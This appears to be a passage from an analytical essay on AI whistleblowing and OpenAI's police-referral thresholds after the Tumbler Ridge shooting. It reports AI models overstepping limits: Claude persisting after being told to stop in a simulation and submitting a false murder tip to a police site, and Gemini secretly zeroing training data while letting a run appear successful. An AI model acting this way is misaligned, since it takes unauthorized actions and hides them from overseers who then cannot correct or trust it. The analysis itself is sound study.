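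Checking inside the company first would remove most false alarms. If managers ruled out 95% of them and passed on every real case, the police would get about 140 reports, 90 of them correct. But if managers were involved in half the frauds and suppressed those reports, the police would never hear about 45 of the cases the model had found. The disagreement is largely about such cases, in which whoever should receive the report has a reason to do nothing.

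*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues for letting models report misconduct outside the company in some cases. AI agents inside a company can read its files and messages, and AI monitors can read the logs of people and other AI systems, so they may see misconduct that few employees know about. Models sometimes report it badly now, but developers treat reporting as a fault and haven't tried to train models to do it well. They could train models to investigate further and match the strength of a report to the evidence.

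This is a good argument for research, but the experiments so far give little reason to trust current models to decide whether to report. If a model reports clean water as pollution, making it more willing to report will not correct its judgment. The calibration that *AIs as Whistleblowers* calls for is also hard to test, because the cases that matter most are rare and the truth may take years to emerge.

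A compromise is to give the model an official reporting channel. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) describes its proposal as closer to auditing than to whistleblowing. A company could authorise a model to write to a compliance officer or, as auditors do when they find an illegal act, to the audit committee. This reduces the risk that the model can report only to the offender, though it doesn't help if the whole leadership is involved.

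The law on outside reports is also unsettled. European rules protect human whistleblowers, but *Whistleblowing and the machine* asks whether those rules would protect a person who sets up an automated system to report, and who would be liable if the system wrongly disclosed confidential information. A model can't pay damages, so the risk would fall on its developer or the company using it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

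In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic accepts that it could in principle be right for Claude to report severe misconduct to outsiders once it has exhausted other options. For now, though, Anthropic asks Claude to "basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing as an option". Its reasons are that Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has not prepared for reports of this kind. Anthropic admits that this departs from what an exemplary human professional might do.

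Claude can still object in the conversation, suggest an alternative, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. It may also use a designated reporting channel if someone with the authority to do so has approved it.

OpenAI had a similar rule for a different reason. In late 2025 its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, barred them from adopting goals of their own, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", which covered whistleblowing. OpenAI has since revised the document. Anthropic's objection could disappear as Claude's judgement improves, but OpenAI's would apply even to a model that was always right. Neither rule limits the companies' own staff, who may refer a dangerous user to the police.

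Both rules set a near-total ban on outside reports instead of a threshold for making them. The ban prevents almost all false alarms, but it misses the cases in which nobody inside will act. Like other bright-line rules, it is easy to test.

A model that raises concerns internally still has to judge when to stop. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a simulation in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that appeared to have failed a safety test. Claude alerted the leadership and kept raising the alarm after a fictional version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, told it to stop. It also helped an employee blow the whistle. This is easier to defend than contacting an outsider directly, because the employee decides whether to report, but the model's view of the evidence still influences that decision. As the Bureau noted, researchers construct such scenarios deliberately,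 which limits what the scenarios can prove.

A ban on outside reports also doesn't guarantee that a model will object openly. In a case study published by Anthropic, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was helping with an AI laboratory's training work when it replaced necessary data with zeros. It let the run appear successful and admitted the change only when someone asked directly. Several other models also interfered without permission but disclosed it. Secret sabotage is worse than an unnecessary report, because the people in charge can check a report and reject it.

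### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Claude wrote "I may have information regarding this case" in the tip form and claimed to have seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page.

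The police's software marked the notification as spam, and no detective saw it. The false alarm doesn't appear to have come from a low threshold for reporting crime. Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), is that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task". On that account, Claude was filling in a form and hadn't weighed any evidence or concluded that the police needed to know something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the behaviour as submitting a sensitive form on a real website, alongside incidents such as working around limits on access to data.

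Claude did have to judge whether submitting the form was allowed. According to Novaknown, the test's rules clearly banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases. The last rule, against submitting "anything destructive", required judgment, and Claude evidently decided that it allowed a made-up sighting in a murder case. A ban on submitting any form would have been clearer, but might not have been enough. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step, but several times Claude submitted them because it expected another confirmation page.

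Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip. The company had begun reviewing old test records in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving those it considered less risky until last. That order was reasonable, but it meant that nobody looked at the Philadelphia test until 28 September. Anthropic stopped the test that day. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms that the company did not notify the police until 7 October.

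The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". Anthropic said it had told them as soon as it finished its technical review. The extra nine days are harder to justify than the first 72, because the police could have disregarded the tip without knowing why Claude had written it. A short warning on 28 September would have taken Anthropic very little effort, and it had no way of knowing then that the tip was in a spam folder.

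## OpenAI's decisions about when to alert the police

Some models have contacted the authorities themselves in tests, but OpenAI's staff make that decision for ChatGPT. Software looks for conversations that suggest violence, and the staff then ban the user, alert the police or do nothing. In June 2025 they banned a user without alerting the police, and eight months later she killed eight people.

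### The Tumbler Ridge case

The user was Jesse Van Rootselaar, from the small town of Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. After OpenAI banned her account, she opened a second one. On 10 February 2026, when she was 18, she shot her mother and half-brother at home, then killed five pupils and a member of staff at her former school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured.

OpenAI gave an account of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. According to O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then decided that the user had broken OpenAI's rules but did not find "credible and imminent planning" that would justify telling the police. OpenAI discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public, and passed it to the police.

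The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. In this account, Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed them, and some urged senior managers to call the police, but the managers declined. Fortune (2026), citing the same newspaper, instead says the dozen employees made the decision themselves.

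Who made the decision is now disputed in court. Lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's safety team found a credible threat and that the department responsible for public relations, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the team. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denies that public relations played any part (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). No court has tested the allegations. The public can't judge how alarming the messages were because OpenAI has refused to give them to British Columbia's government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

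### A chain of thresholds

A case has to pass several thresholds before it reaches the police. OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes the current process, and O'Leary's letter shows that the account went through the same main steps in 2025.

| Step | Question | Answer in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Are there signs of danger or of a broken rule? | Yes |
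| Human review | Is the concern real when read in context? | Yes |
| Ban | Did the user break the rules? | Yes |
| Referral | Is there an imminent and credible risk to other people? | No |

Today, the most serious cases also get a longer investigation before the decision on referral, in which staff assess the risk using structured criteria.

Better detection would not have changed the outcome in June, because the software found the account and people read the messages, but the case stopped at the referral step. Suppose the software flags 90% of users who are planning an attack, reviewers forward 90% of those flagged, and half of the forwarded cases are referred to the police. The process then refers 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 40.5%, of the planners. Perfect software would raise this to only 45%, but referring 90% of the forwarded cases would raise it to 73%.

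OpenAI's system for recognising banned users later failed to detect the second account. The company has promised to improve that system, which matters because a ban does little to stop someone who can sign up again.

OpenAI needs different thresholds for banning users and for reporting them to the police because a wrongful report can do more harm. A user who loses an account by mistake can appeal, while a user whom OpenAI wrongly reports may face armed police. It can therefore be reasonable to ban people without reporting them, although a ban protects OpenAI's service more than it protects anyone the user might attack.

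### The revised criteria

In her letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for referring users to the police more flexible, because users may be dangerous even if they never mention the target, means and timing of an attack to ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. The April post describes the same approach.

OpenAI has not published the old or new criteria in full, but the change implies that the old ones relied heavily on those three details. As an illustration, if people planning an attack mentioned each detail half of the time, independently of the others, a rule requiring all three would catch one planner in eight, and a rule requiring at least two would catch half. The looser rule would also catch more novelists, angry teenagers and people with violent fantasies, which is presumably why OpenAI wants experts to read the hard cases.

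OpenAI still requires the risk to be "imminent" before it alerts the police. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after OpenAI banned her, and few people would call an attack eight months away imminent. If OpenAI would now refer her account to the police, it must either be using the word loosely or have seen signs that she might act sooner.

Requiring a threat to be imminent before alerting the police is sensible when a company can keep watching the user. A doctor may similarly wait a day before treating a mild symptom because another examination will provide more evidence. But once OpenAI bans an account, it sees no more messages there, and it may not find the user's next account. If the evidence won't improve, waiting has little value, and the decision should depend on the chance of an attack at any point in the future, rather than only soon.

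OpenAI had probably begun revising the criteria before the attack, since O'Leary wrote that it had brought in the experts "several months ago". She doesn't mention in her letter going back over accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. That would have been an easy way to find cases just below the old threshold, because reviewers had already identified those accounts. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon asked the company in March to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year.

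### Judging a threshold by one known outcome

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if the company discovered it today. Outsiders can't check this without the messages and the criteria. Even if true, it is weak evidence that the new threshold is a good one, because a company can always lower a threshold far enough to catch one case whose outcome it knows. To judge the threshold, outsiders would need to know how many other users it would catch.

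Suppose 1,000 accounts looked as worrying as this one in June 2025 and only one of the users went on to attack anyone. Each user then had a 0.1% chance of attacking someone, and reviewers who doubted that any particular user would act were nearly always right. But to minimize expected harm, OpenAI should still have referred all 1,000 if a missed attack was more than 1,000 times as bad as a referral, which is arguable when an attack may kill eight people.

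This assumes that a referral would have prevented the attack. British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit that one phone call could have prevented it, but the result would have depended on what the police found and what the law let them do. If the police could prevent only a quarter of such attacks, the probability needed to justify a referral would be four times as high.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, accepts that reporting the account would have been better than only banning it. But he argues that people should judge OpenAI by its process and whether the company followed it, rather than by hindsight. This standard is fair to the individual reviewers but too generous to the company, because OpenAI also chose the threshold for alerting the police, and staff can follow a badly placed threshold perfectly.

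A fairer test would mix the account with others that OpenAI banned for similar reasons and give them to experts who did not know the outcomes. If the experts referred this account and few of the rest, the original reviewers probably misread it. If they referred almost all of them, the disagreement would be about the threshold for referral.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day. It added that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. As Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out, it did not give:

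- a figure for any earlier quarter
- the number of users or conversations from which the cases came
- the countries or agencies that received the referrals
- the number that led to arrests or charges

OpenAI also did not publish an error rate or the number of cases its staff reviewed. Without an earlier figure for comparison, readers cannot tell how much the revised criteria changed the number of referrals. The total would be a large increase if OpenAI had made 20 referrals in the same quarter of 2025, and a small one if it had made 180.

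To support its claim, OpenAI linked to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and one about an arrest in Brazil. Some of the people OpenAI refers to the police are clearly dangerous. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month and recorded details of places she often visited. After OpenAI reported him, a court sentenced him to eight years' probation. But a few successful referrals don't show how many others were mistaken.

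OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including any of the missing figures. It has also added responses that don't involve the police. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on violence. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Alerting a parent has less serious consequences than alerting the police, so the threshold can reasonably be lower.

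### Why false alarms dominate

Planned violence is so rare that even an excellent process would probably report more harmless people than dangerous ones. The figures in the following example are assumptions, chosen so that the number of referrals is close to OpenAI's. Suppose 500 million people use ChatGPT in a quarter and 100 of them discuss an attack they intend to carry out.

1. The software flags 90% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else.
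2. Human reviewers pass on 80% of the flagged planners and 1% of the other flagged users.
3. Investigators refer 75% of the remaining planners and 3% of the others.

| After this step | Planners | Other people | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | 90 | 500,000 | 1 in 5,600 |
| Human review | 72 | 5,000 | 1 in 70 |
| Referral | 54 | 150 | 1 in 4 |

The process wrongly refers only three in every 10 million harmless users, but almost three-quarters of its referrals are false alarms. If only 10 users were planning an attack, about 5 of the 155 referrals (3.5%) would be correct.

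OpenAI could catch more planners if its investigators referred more cases to the police. If they referred 95% of the planners whose cases reached them and 20% of the other people, they would report about 14 more planners and 850 more harmless people, or about 60 harmless people for each extra planner. Many people would accept 60 brief, polite police visits to prevent a school shooting, but not 60 arrests, so the right threshold for OpenAI depends partly on how the police respond.

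In the example, the process misses 46 planners. The software never flags 10 of them, and OpenAI has almost no chance of finding those 10 among 500 million users. Another 18 are among the roughly 4,900 cases that investigators read and decide not to refer. OpenAI could look for these misses by checking whether anyone in those cases later appeared in reports of violence. The last threshold, where the Tumbler Ridge case stopped, is therefore the easiest to audit.

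False alarms are hard to count. If the police visit someone who then attacks no one, the visit may have prevented an attack, or the person may never have intended one.

### An arrest in Brazil

The Brazilian case shows how badly a referral can harm someone who may be innocent. According to BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026), a 36-year-old farmer spent almost two months exchanging messages with ChatGPT that police believe describe plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. In one message, he wrote that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his son, but that the person had refused because his son was a child.

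OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. State police arrested the farmer on 19 June, three days after the case reached them, because they believed he planned to kill his son before the 20th. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope, and the officer in charge said the search had corroborated everything OpenAI provided.

The farmer denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer argues that he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. He spent 54 days in custody before delays in the investigation led to his release on 13 August. By mid-September prosecutors had not charged him, but he had to wear an electronic monitor and could not contact his son or the boy's mother. Under Brazilian law, planning a crime is normally not an offence until the person starts to carry it out. Investigators were still examining his phone and the bottles for evidence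 that he had started to.

If the police have described the messages accurately, OpenAI was right to refer the farmer. Messages that named a victim, discussed ways to kill him and apparently set a date would probably have met even a strict version of the criteria. The referral would still be right if the farmer is innocent, because a referral is a request for the police to investigate and does not establish guilt. But OpenAI can't control what happens afterwards, and it has to consider that a person it refers may spend weeks in custody.

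What the company sends to the police also matters. According to Rijo, the farmer's lawyer complains that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. A violent message may look different if the chatbot had encouraged it or if it was part of a story the user was writing with the chatbot. Sending the full exchange would reveal more private information but make it easier for the police to recognise a false alarm.

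### Why child-safety reports are so much more common

OpenAI makes far more reports about the sexual exploitation of children than about violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house, from January to June 2026. That is about 700 a day, about 300 times the later rate of referrals for violence. The page gives no figure for violence.

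American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, and the material itself is illegal. Software can often recognise a known image by comparing its digital fingerprint with a list. Reviewers still have to judge some new images, but they rarely need to predict what the user will do, as they must with a threat of violence. Most violent writing is also legal. OpenAI's different handling of the two therefore doesn't show that it takes violence less seriously.

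The reports also go to a specialised organisation that receives them from many companies and passes them to the right police force. No comparable body seems to handle threats people make in conversations with chatbots. The Brazilian referral had to go through the FBI, a federal ministry and the state police.

### Privacy and public safety

Geist opposes laws that would make companies report more of their users. He argues that a low threshold for reporting could expose harmless people to police investigations, and that a legal duty to report would encourage companies to monitor users more closely. He also expects the same standard to spread to emails, text messages and documents stored online.

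Some of the harm would fall on people whom nobody reports. Someone with violent thoughts might stop confiding in a chatbot that could have calmed them down or persuaded them to get help. OpenAI would also have less evidence about the most dangerous people.

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. He called OpenAI's changes "cold comfort" to those affected by the shooting, according to The Logic. Two weeks after the attack, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) urged federal ministers to regulate chatbots immediately. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, objects to letting companies regulate themselves. He told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are those who profit from them.

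The privacy objection is weaker for cases like Tumbler Ridge than for chatbot conversations in general. OpenAI's software had already scanned the conversations and its employees had already read them, so a referral would only have disclosed them to the police as well. A law could require companies to report serious threats they have found without requiring them to search for more, but that would give companies a reason not to look. If the law also punished companies for missing threats they should have found, they would have to search more conversations, as Geist fears.

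### Laws and lawsuits that could set the threshold

Global News noted after the shooting that Canadian privacy law does not require companies to report troubling behaviour to the police. In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would regulate chatbots and create a Digital Safety Commission. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 5% of a company's worldwide revenue or C$20 million, whichever is greater.

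According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, the bill would require companies to publish any protocols they have for escalating serious risks and to disclose how often they notify the police. It would not set a threshold for calling the police. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* says the relevant section covers a company's criteria only if it has any, so a company could apparently comply by stating that it has none. But GALA explains that the new commission could issue guidance on when to contact the police. Geist similarly recommends publishing the standards and the number of reports first, then writing common rules if the standards prove too strict.

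The courts may act sooner. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April, and 30 other people who were at the school sued on 2 September. British Columbia followed on 21 September. The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia.

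A court order could directly set a threshold for alerting the police. Damages would only make failing to report a threat more expensive for OpenAI, and because these lawsuits all concern such failures, they give the company the same reason to over-report that banks have. A trial might also make the June 2025 messages public, which would let outsiders judge OpenAI's original decision.

### Other companies

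Less is known about when other AI companies contact the police. The Logic reports that Solomon demanded details of the safety protocols of AI platforms operating in Canada.

Companies other than OpenAI can also flag ChatGPT conversations. In September 2025 a 13-year-old in Florida asked ChatGPT how to kill his friend in class. According to Geekflare's *Florida Teen Arrested After Asking ChatGPT About Killing His Friend*, the question triggered an alert from Gaggle, software that schools use to monitor pupils. The school immediately told its police officer, and the boy was arrested. He reportedly said he was joking about a classmate who had been annoying him. A school has good reason to act quickly when the possible victim is in the building, but staff who know the pupil could first find him and ask what he meant.
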